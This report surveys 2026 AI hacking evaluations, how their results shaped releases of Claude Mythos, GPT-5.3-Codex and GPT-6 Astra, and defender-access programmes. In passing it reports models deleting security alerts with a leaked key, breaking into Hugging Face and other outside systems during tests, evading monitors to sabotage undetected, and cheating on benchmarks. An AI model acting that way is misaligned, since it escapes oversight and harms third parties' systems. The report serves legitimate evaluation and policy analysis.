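Irregular graded the real products by predicted difficulty, but its predictions were not very accurate. Both models did slightly better on the challenges it graded hard than on those it graded medium, so experts may find it difficult to guess which real targets are safe from a given model.

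The new flaws Astra found included a memory flaw in a widely used database, which let it run commands on the server, and another in a common browser's JavaScript engine, though Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. This last flaw is a permissions error, a type that ExploitBench's V8 flaws do not include. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

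### Was Mythos overrated?

Anthropic said in April that Mythos was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics objected that outsiders could not check this claim. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted an expert who found it unclear under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. In June the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details of its results.

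The public evidence on exploits favours Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and estimated that Mythos was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people saw little difference between the two because they looked at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, or at results from an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

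Schneier has a better case on finding flaws, the subject of his post. The best models had nearly mastered every public test of this skill that Epoch knew of. In May, the number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it.

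The closest evidence to a direct comparison comes from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. After its maintainers had used several AI scanners, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos could find. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left, so even a much better model would have found little. Schneier's flat denial is stronger than this evidence supports, and he offers no comparison of his own.

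Epoch concludes that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This would still be useful, because people have to check every report. Newer models have also outscored Mythos Preview on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, its successor Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 59%.

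### Matching the test to the risk

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* gives four criteria for whether a test suits a particular risk. The test should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, be closely tied to the harm in question and follow sound measurement practice. The paper uses these criteria to assess how well three example tests suit the risk from unknown flaws in open-source code, and the tests meet them to different degrees.

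HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the tests, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. An attacker would have no such help, so success is weak evidence that a model could attack real software, but a model that fails is unlikely to succeed without the help. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more of an attack. The paper rates CyberGym highest for its range of flaws and statistical reliability, and suggests that a regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if a model does well.

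The paper appeared in February 2026, and by June Epoch considered CyberGym nearly exhausted. The paper calls CyberGym a highly realistic test of discovery and exploitation, which seems generous because the test describes the flaw to the model and counts a crash as success. ExploitBench covers exploitation much better, but it also gives the model the flaw. Irregular's tests on real products are a closer match for the risk the paper addresses.

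Zero Energy is realistic in many respects but doesn't measure changes in ability well. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and both Astra models always did, so the pass rate shows an improvement over Sol but no difference between the two Astras. AISI could still compare the Astras by time, since GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, almost three times as long as its successor's.

### Which conclusions a score supports

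These scores are most reliable for predicting whether a model can exploit known flaws in browser engines. A model that does well on ExploitBench can probably exploit other recent V8 flaws, because real attackers start from much the same position. They have the published fix and the source code, and must get past the usual defences. Mythos succeeded with several types of memory error, so the skill may well extend to similar flaws in other complex programs. ExploitBench is weaker evidence about web applications, or about permission errors like the one Astra found on the phone.

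If a model finds a previously unknown flaw in a real product and the find is confirmed, that proves the model can find that flaw. But the number of finds is a poor measure of ability, because it also depends on how much someone spent and how thoroughly others had already searched the code. Planting flaws in the code lets an evaluator count how many the AI missed. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. However, planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

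The Last Ones is evidence that several models can take over a small, poorly defended company network once they are inside. Zero Energy is evidence that the two Astra models can do the same to some company networks with strong technical controls but nobody watching. Neither supports a prediction about a network with an alert security team. Astra has not improved at avoiding detection, so its other gains may not carry over to such a network. There is even less evidence on industrial systems, most of it from three successful runs by Mythos in one simulation.

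## Do the results change how developers release their models?

Developers handled three major releases in 2026 differently after cyber tests. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with extra monitoring. In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but blocked its strongest hacking functions. Both companies cite test results as a main reason, and the details mostly support this. But no rule required Anthropic to restrict Mythos, and some of OpenAI's delay followed a real attack by its own models.

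### How a threshold leads to safeguards

A frontier safety framework is the published policy in which a developer sets its capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. The thresholds below come from the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 list and, for OpenAI, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.)

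| Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them |
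| OpenAI, High | Remove the bottlenecks to larger attack campaigns, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

Google DeepMind and Meta have more left to decide after testing than OpenAI does. An evaluator can test for much of OpenAI's Critical level by having a model try to hack hardened software. Google DeepMind's threshold also requires an estimate of harm, which a test score doesn't provide. Meta's threshold depends partly on how quickly defenders patch, so a model that crosses it today could fall back below it if they became faster.

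Reaching a threshold doesn't usually stop a release. At OpenAI, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

### The safety case

That last judgement is the hard part, and other industries have a method for it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear plants, railways and airlines use them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, showed how a developer might write one for hacking ability:

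1. Claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Break the claim into attack scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model lets a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice security specialist.
3. Choose tasks that stand in for each scenario, such as capture-the-flag exercises, and justify the choice with expert opinion or trials on people.
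4. Test the model on those tasks and show that it doesn't raise the attacker to the next level of skill.

The developer picks the scenarios that are easiest for a model. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.

Each step rests on an assumption that could be wrong. The list of scenarios might be incomplete, or the exercises might not represent real attacks well. Goemans and colleagues want developers to include these weak points, which they call defeaters, in the case. They also accept that nobody can list attacks that don't exist yet, so the developer must watch for new ones after release and plan how to revise the case.

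The template uses an inability argument, which is that the model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose this argument because it was the simplest and the one developers mostly relied on at the time. The argument no longer works once a model passes the tests. The alternatives they mention are control (the safeguards would stop the model) and trustworthiness (the model could do harm but reliably won't).

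Developers have since had to make those harder arguments. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote an internal report on why its safeguards were sufficient and published a summary without details that might help attackers. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which explain how its models' abilities, the likely threats and its safeguards combine to determine the overall risk. These documents have much the same purpose as a safety case, but they depend far more on the safeguards working.

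### GPT-5.3-Codex: a precautionary rating

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of the High threshold but expected models to cross it soon. Before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI was already planning as though every new model might reach it.

OpenAI had studied past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills, so it used one test for each skill. Professional-level capture-the-flag exercises tested finding and exploiting flaws, simulated networks tested carrying out whole attacks, and CVE-Bench, which uses real web applications, tested consistency. A model had to pass all three to count as possibly High. OpenAI said that passing didn't prove that a model was High, because the model could still fall short of a large attack on hardened targets.

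GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, though not by a wide margin on every test. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the capture-the-flag test, but clearly better on the network test, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. One of the scenarios it failed was about avoiding detection. The model triggered too many alerts, found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI closed the loophole, the model failed the scenario.

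The earlier model missed the High rating because it wasn't consistent enough. But on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, it scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. If this score separated the two models, the High rating depended on that small gap.

Results from outside tests were also mixed. On small tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, Irregular measured success rates of 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for GPT-5.2-thinking, though it didn't use the same tools throughout. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios.

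OpenAI therefore wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High but couldn't rule it out. However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI released the model on the day it announced the rating. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and used monitors to send suspicious traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2. Anyone who logged in got the advanced functions by default, but frequent users of the riskier ones had to prove their identity through a new programme for trusted users.

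OpenAI says the safeguards took months to build, so it must have started before it had this model's final results. The rising scores of earlier models better explain why it started. But the tests do seem to have determined which release got the safeguards first, because OpenAI didn't treat GPT-5.2-Codex as High even though it was expecting a High model by then.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a restriction that no rule required

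Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) announced that the company would not make the model generally available, largely because of its hacking ability.

The standard tests had little influence on Anthropic's decision about how to release Mythos. The model solved all 35 capture-the-flag challenges in each of ten attempts, so they could not measure the limits of its ability. Anthropic put more weight on tests with real software. In one, it gave Mythos 50 types of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser, with the sandbox turned off, and asked for an exploit. Mythos reliably produced one, while Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model, had earlier produced two in several hundred attempts.

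Almost all of Mythos's successes used the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed them and ran the test again. Mythos still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus could exploit only one, and did so unreliably. Anthropic also reported that Mythos had found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers without help.

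Other results showed limits to what Mythos could do. It failed on a simulated industrial network, and when outside testers examined the model, it could not find a new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox.

Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. It monitored these organisations but didn't block their requests. For later public models, it planned to block clearly malicious uses, such as writing worms, and, in most cases, exploit development.

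Claude Fable 5, a later release for general users, came with such safeguards. Anthropic admitted that they were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests. CyberScoop noted that if Fable 5's cybersecurity answers came entirely from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, users would get impressive but not unique hacking help. Anthropic had described Opus 4.8 as "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview". So the public got a newer general model before it got Mythos's hacking skills.

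Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to withhold Mythos didn't come from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, the model's system card assesses the risks from misaligned models, automated research, and two kinds of risk from chemical and biological weapons, but not the risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted the model even though it concluded that catastrophic risk remained low.

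Anthropic may have had other motives for the restriction, such as gaining publicity or saving scarce computing power. Its choice of partners is some evidence against the second motive. A company that was only rationing computing power could have sold access to the highest bidders for any purpose, and had no obvious reason to insist on cybersecurity work or include open-source maintainers. The publicity motive is harder to rule out, because the restriction would have attracted attention whether or not Anthropic was sincere. Still, this was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without selling that model generally, and the cyber results are the best explanation for the change.

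### GPT-6 Astra: a Critical model goes on sale

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and it described the evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, the test built on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it made a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. On this version, Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at running its own code, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

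In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, a step ExploitBench leaves out, and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

One of the two ways a model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical requires zero-day exploits for "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's summary of its finding matches this criterion, but the examples it gave were one browser and one operating system. In Irregular's tests, described earlier, no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. OpenAI may have set the rating a little early, which is safer than setting it too late.

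The delays had two causes, an attack by OpenAI's models and Astra's early results. After its models broke into Hugging Face during a July test, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to secure its systems. *Path to Astra* links this pause to the attack, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both causes as reasons for slowing down. Astra wasn't involved in the attack, so OpenAI might well have paused training even if Astra had scored poorly.

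Other steps are easier to trace to the tests. On 7 August OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools; previously it had required monitoring only for training and evaluation. It delayed its largest planned training run, meant for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Selected organisations got it first, and OpenAI promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version could review code for flaws but not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers had the advanced functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to approved defenders.

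OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relies on both control and trustworthiness. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate filters and monitors are meant to catch the rest. OpenAI also reports that Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems in a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, while Sol without its safeguards tried in 56% of runs.

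OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also discloses a serious weakness in this case, which is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Goemans and colleagues would call this a defeater. OpenAI replies that the evidence comes mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

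### Commercial pressure

The Critical rating delayed OpenAI and led it to restrict some functions, but OpenAI still sold the model. OpenAI decides how dangerous its model is and whether its safeguards are good enough, and it earns money if it decides they are. It also doesn't pay for most of the damage if it is wrong. It therefore gives up fairly little by assigning a precautionary rating, and a frightening one may even help sell the model.

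OpenAI says the precautions caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. The safeguards can also interrupt customers' legitimate work that has nothing to do with security. These burdens make it unlikely that the ratings are only for show, but they don't settle whether OpenAI would permanently withhold a model if the safeguards weren't working.

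### Rules that change

Test results oblige a developer to act only if it has committed in advance to do so. Anthropic weakened its commitment in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its safety policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

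The new version also changed how Anthropic uses test results. Previously, Anthropic had to decide whether each model required a fixed set of safeguards. It must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the emphasis is now on an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic presents this as a stricter duty to explain itself. It also argues that Mythos was too capable for most tests with objective scores to be useful, so it had to rely on judgement.

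When a threshold depends on judgement, a company can more easily change it after seeing the results. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" certain attackers. Anthropic concedes that, if this wording is taken literally, Mythos and many other models already meet it. It says the literal reading misses the danger it had in mind, and that it will probably rewrite the threshold. That may be a sensible correction, but a company that wanted to avoid its own rules could make the same argument. OpenAI also announced in August that it would revise its framework, though it did so while adding safeguards.

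Anthropic restricted Mythos within weeks of dropping the pause pledge, which shows that a developer can be cautious without a binding rule. But Anthropic was also free to release the model. In the Mythos card, the company calls it "alarming" that the world is heading quickly towards superhuman AI without stronger mechanisms to keep the whole industry safe.

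## Do other developers and evaluators take up the same tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic had more cyber tests in common by September 2026 than at the start of the year. In February, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine public tests that its member companies had cited in reports on their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both cited only one of them, SWE-bench Verified, which measures ordinary programming rather than hacking. Their system cards from July and September have three hacking tests in common. The Forum's list was incomplete, so the real increase may be smaller. There is much less evidence about other developers. A test can also appear in many system cards without changing anyone's decision.

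### How a test spreads

ExploitBench, the test built from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, came out in 2026 with a public leaderboard, and AI developers and government testers began using it within months. In June, Anthropic included it in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI used it for GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Astra. British and American government testers ran it on Kimi K3, and they didn't need permission from the model's Chinese developer because the model is open-weight.

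CAISI runs tests that others built, including Cybench and ExploitBench. But publishing a test isn't always enough for others to run it, because someone has to set up the vulnerable machines, isolate them, connect the model and grade the results. AISI reduces this work with Inspect, an open-source testing framework it released in 2024. Evaluators can write a task once and run it on models from different companies, or use ready-made versions of public tests such as Cybench. They can still choose different settings and keep their scores private.

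Wider use can improve a test. In SEC-Bench Pro, models try to find flaws in JavaScript engines. OpenAI found that the public grading program often couldn't trace a crash to the right part of the code, which kept scores artificially low. The company built a better grader and told the test's maintainer about it.

Developers can also take up a test through the company that made it. Irregular ran CyScenarioBench, its set of multi-stage attacks, on OpenAI's models, and in July Anthropic added the test to its system card for Claude Opus 5.

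The last step in a test's adoption is inclusion in a code of practice or a law. Independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came out in July 2025. Developers that sign it agree to assess whether their most capable models could enable cyberattacks, to test them with up-to-date methods and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code gives examples of suitable methods, such as benchmarks and human uplift studies, but doesn't require any particular cyber test, so two companies could comply without using any of the same tests. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish everything they send. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the testing duties.

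There isn't yet an agreed set of tests that a law could require. The Forum recommends judging a model on several kinds of evidence together, but says the right combination is still unclear.

### Which tests developers report

Companies differ in how much they publish. The AI blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.5* that when Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it described its safety tests briefly and withheld many results. He made the same complaint about Anthropic's 150-page system card that month, though he found it far more informative.

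Outsiders test some models whose developers are not in the Forum. The security company Gray Swan compares models from many developers on 17 criteria, including cybersecurity, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Developer | Source and date | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro, SRE-Bench, two in-house tests, three sets from Irregular; names of products attacked in expert-led tests not disclosed |
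| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 card, July 2026 | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, AISI's cyber ranges |
| Google | Forum's list, February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified; many Gemini 3 Pro results not disclosed (November 2025) |
| Meta | Forum's list, February 2026 | Cybench, CyberSecEval 4 |
| xAI | Gray Swan's tracker, December 2026 | Outside tests of Grok 4.7 |
| Moonshot AI | UK AISI and CAISI, 2026 | Outside tests of Kimi K3, including ExploitBench and The Last Ones |
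| DeepSeek | Forescout, 2026 | Outside tests of DeepSeek v3.2 on small tasks and OpenNDS |

The last three rows cover only outside tests, and the developers in those rows may also publish their own results. ExploitGym gives a model a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and the model must turn them into a working attack. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program works without its source code.

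### Why mentions are a poor measure of influence

Cybench was the most widely cited hacking test on the Forum's list, with mentions from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta. Only OpenAI cited CVE-Bench, but that test had more influence on a developer's decision about a model. OpenAI used it in deciding to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, while Cybench had become too easy to affect Anthropic's decision on Mythos.

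Citations also keep accumulating after developers stop using a test. In November 2025, Anthropic ran Cybench on Claude Opus 4.5, along with challenges on websites, cryptography and networks. Seven months later, the Sonnet 5 system card included none of these among its cyber tests. OpenAI retired CVE-Bench and its own capture-the-flag test by September because models had nearly mastered them. Download counts can also mislead, because an automated system may download a test thousands of times, while a regulator who bases a decision on it may need only one copy.

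A better measure of uptake would count the developers that ran the same version of a test and published their scores. Measuring influence would also require checking whether they had said beforehand what score would change their plans. Few tests would meet these criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic both use ExploitBench, but OpenAI's stronger evidence for rating Astra as Critical came from expert-led attacks on a real browser and operating system. Other developers can't repeat those tests because OpenAI hasn't named the products.

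Anthropic's other risk ratings have the same problem. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), thezvi complained that the company hadn't said what biology score would trigger its next threshold. Without such a commitment, outsiders can't easily tell whether a test influenced the decision or was only included in the report about it.

### Why scores from different companies don't match

The Forum warns that evaluators connect models to different hacking tools and prompt them differently, which makes developers' results hard to compare. Developers also may not run the same questions. Anthropic used 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges for Mythos, according to *Section 3*, an online digest of the Mythos card. For Astra, OpenAI used the May 2026 version of SEC-Bench Pro, although a newer version also covers Linux. OpenAI also changed its ExploitBench scoring to match the public leaderboard more closely,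 which raised scores slightly.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how they are counted. On ExploitBench, OpenAI gives a model five tries at each flaw and awards full credit if any one of them succeeds completely. A company that averaged the five tries could report a much lower score for the same model. On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 88% of challenges on the first try and 99.2% within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

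Refusals can make test results understate a model's ability. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a human uplift study, half of the participants with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. On a biology test in the Astra card, Astra scored 63%, but the score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get an upper limit.

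OpenAI's comparison with its rivals has some of these weaknesses. In the table that noze reproduces, only ExploitGym has scores for all four models. OpenAI tested Astra without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic sells one of the rivals, Claude Fable 5.1, with strict cyber safeguards, so the comparison would be unfair if those safeguards were on during the tests.

Models also differ in how often they cheat. In Gray Swan's tests, the rate ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. ExploitGym uses an AI judge to check for one type of cheating, in which the model takes a shortcut instead of using the intended flaw.

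A neutral tester can remove many of these differences by running every model itself. On AISI's expert-level exercises, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 20 points below GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch. But a neutral tester can still miss an important difference between models if the test doesn't measure it. According to Epoch AI, Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 in building exploits became clear only with newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

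Human uplift studies are even harder to compare, because the result also depends on the participants' skills and the tools available to the control group. RAND recommends that researchers develop standard versions of these studies.

### Would defensive tests make software safer?

Most of these tests measure attack skills, but RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* argues that AI benchmarks could make software safer. Developers compete for high scores on programming tests, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all cited SWE-bench Verified. If a popular programming test deducted points for insecure code, developers would have a reason to train their models to write safer code. Programmers who used those models could benefit without reading a system card or installing anything extra.

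CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) makes a broader case for defensive tests. It cites a Verizon report in which 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a flaw, the most common way in, while the other 69% began with stolen passwords, phishing and other methods. CrowdStrike wants tests of whether AI can spot an intruder, piece together what happened and respond. It thinks developers neglect these skills partly because they are harder to score than an exploit, which either works or doesn't.

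CrowdStrike, which sells security services, argues that good tests need data from real intrusions, which it has and AI developers mostly lack. It also wants tests tailored to each customer, which would help a bank choose a product but would be hard for other developers to adopt. Developers could adopt a shared test of secure programming much more easily, though it would do little about flaws in existing software.

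Attack and defence skills also overlap. One of the skills CrowdStrike most wants to test is imitating real attackers, which lets companies check whether their alarms work. A model trained to do this well could also help real attackers. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, models try to break into software similar to the company's internal systems, and OpenAI uses the results to help decide what to strengthen. Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets. All but one of the software flaws in the test were zero-days, which OpenAI is reporting to the maintainers.

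### When a test becomes training material

Publishing a test helps it spread, but models can then memorise the answers and score better without becoming more dangerous. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another V8 flaw from 2024 and used that to run its own code. According to noze, Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39% on OpenAI's version with newer flaws. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memorisation might explain only part of the drop.

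The more serious worry is that developers could make models better at hacking by training them on hacking tasks. Anthropic says it avoided training Claude Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, according to SecurityWeek. The model found flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 but was far worse at exploiting them. Avoiding such training may have limited its ability to exploit them, but Opus 5 is also a cheaper model and might have been weaker anyway.

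Keeping tests secret helps keep scores accurate, but it wouldn't stop models from learning to hack. Anthropic thinks Opus 5's cyber skills probably came from general improvements, and a developer that wanted to train on hacking tasks could write its own. An outside tester can keep its tasks private and still run them on models from several companies, if those companies provide access.

### Anthropic's halt to outside testing

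In 2026, some cyber tests reached computer systems outside the test environment. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. It then paused all external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it also paused some higher-risk training.

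External testing had resumed by 31 August. Reuters reported that the halt had lasted "several weeks", but Anthropic used that phrase for the pause in training and did not say how long external testing had stopped.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain rules. By default, the test environment must have no internet access. Before a test, evaluators should have the model try to escape the environment under close supervision. They should also check that the task can be solved, because models often look for another way to finish an impossible task. Evaluators must tell the model what it may and may not do. In the prompt, they should write "You should not access the internet" rather than claim that there is no access, since that claim might be wrong. During the test, a monitor must stop any run that breaks the rules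 and alert a person.

These rules could spread faster than any published test, because Anthropic controls access to its unreleased models. They could also lower scores. If a monitor stops a run that would have succeeded, the model will look weaker than in earlier tests without a monitor, so evaluators should report how many runs the monitor stopped.

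## Which defenders get the strongest models, and do they use them?

Anthropic and OpenAI both let vetted defenders use their models with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers face. By September 2026 OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools. If the number were 200,000, OpenAI would have reached about 1% of them. Approved defenders also need people who can run the model, check what it finds and fix the flaws.

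### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that organisations responsible for important software could use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything like it. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, counts twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations (*AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*). The twelve included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

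On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries. They included organisations in power, water, health care and communications, sectors with few members in the first group. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most members' code could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then let vetted security teams use weaker models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. The conditions below are from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which gives the rules in force in early December.

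| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

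Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) shows a large difference between tiers. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, with each tier's safeguards. Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the model succeeded in the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

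The low score for Defense Access is intentional because its members aren't supposed to carry out whole attacks. The test didn't measure how often the safeguards interrupt permitted work, though Anthropic admits they still do.

### Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began as a pilot in February, with identity checks introduced alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

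A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI said it was expanding its own trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company said it didn't think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred to grant access by objective criteria, and wanted to automate the checks over time.

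OpenAI later launched Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, and Daybreak Red offers a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for validating exploits and more advanced research, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with little money, starting in the United States. Water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers get priority. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that the company wants recipients to use it within six months. The following week, in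 a post about access for the US government, OpenAI promised to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at half price.

### The case for giving defenders priority

Both programmes are forms of differential access, which means controlling who can use a powerful model so that defenders gain more than attackers. Withholding the model from everyone wouldn't stop attackers from getting similar abilities for long. They could use an open-weight model slightly behind the best or steal a model, and some governments could build their own. Defenders would then face AI-assisted attacks without comparable tools.

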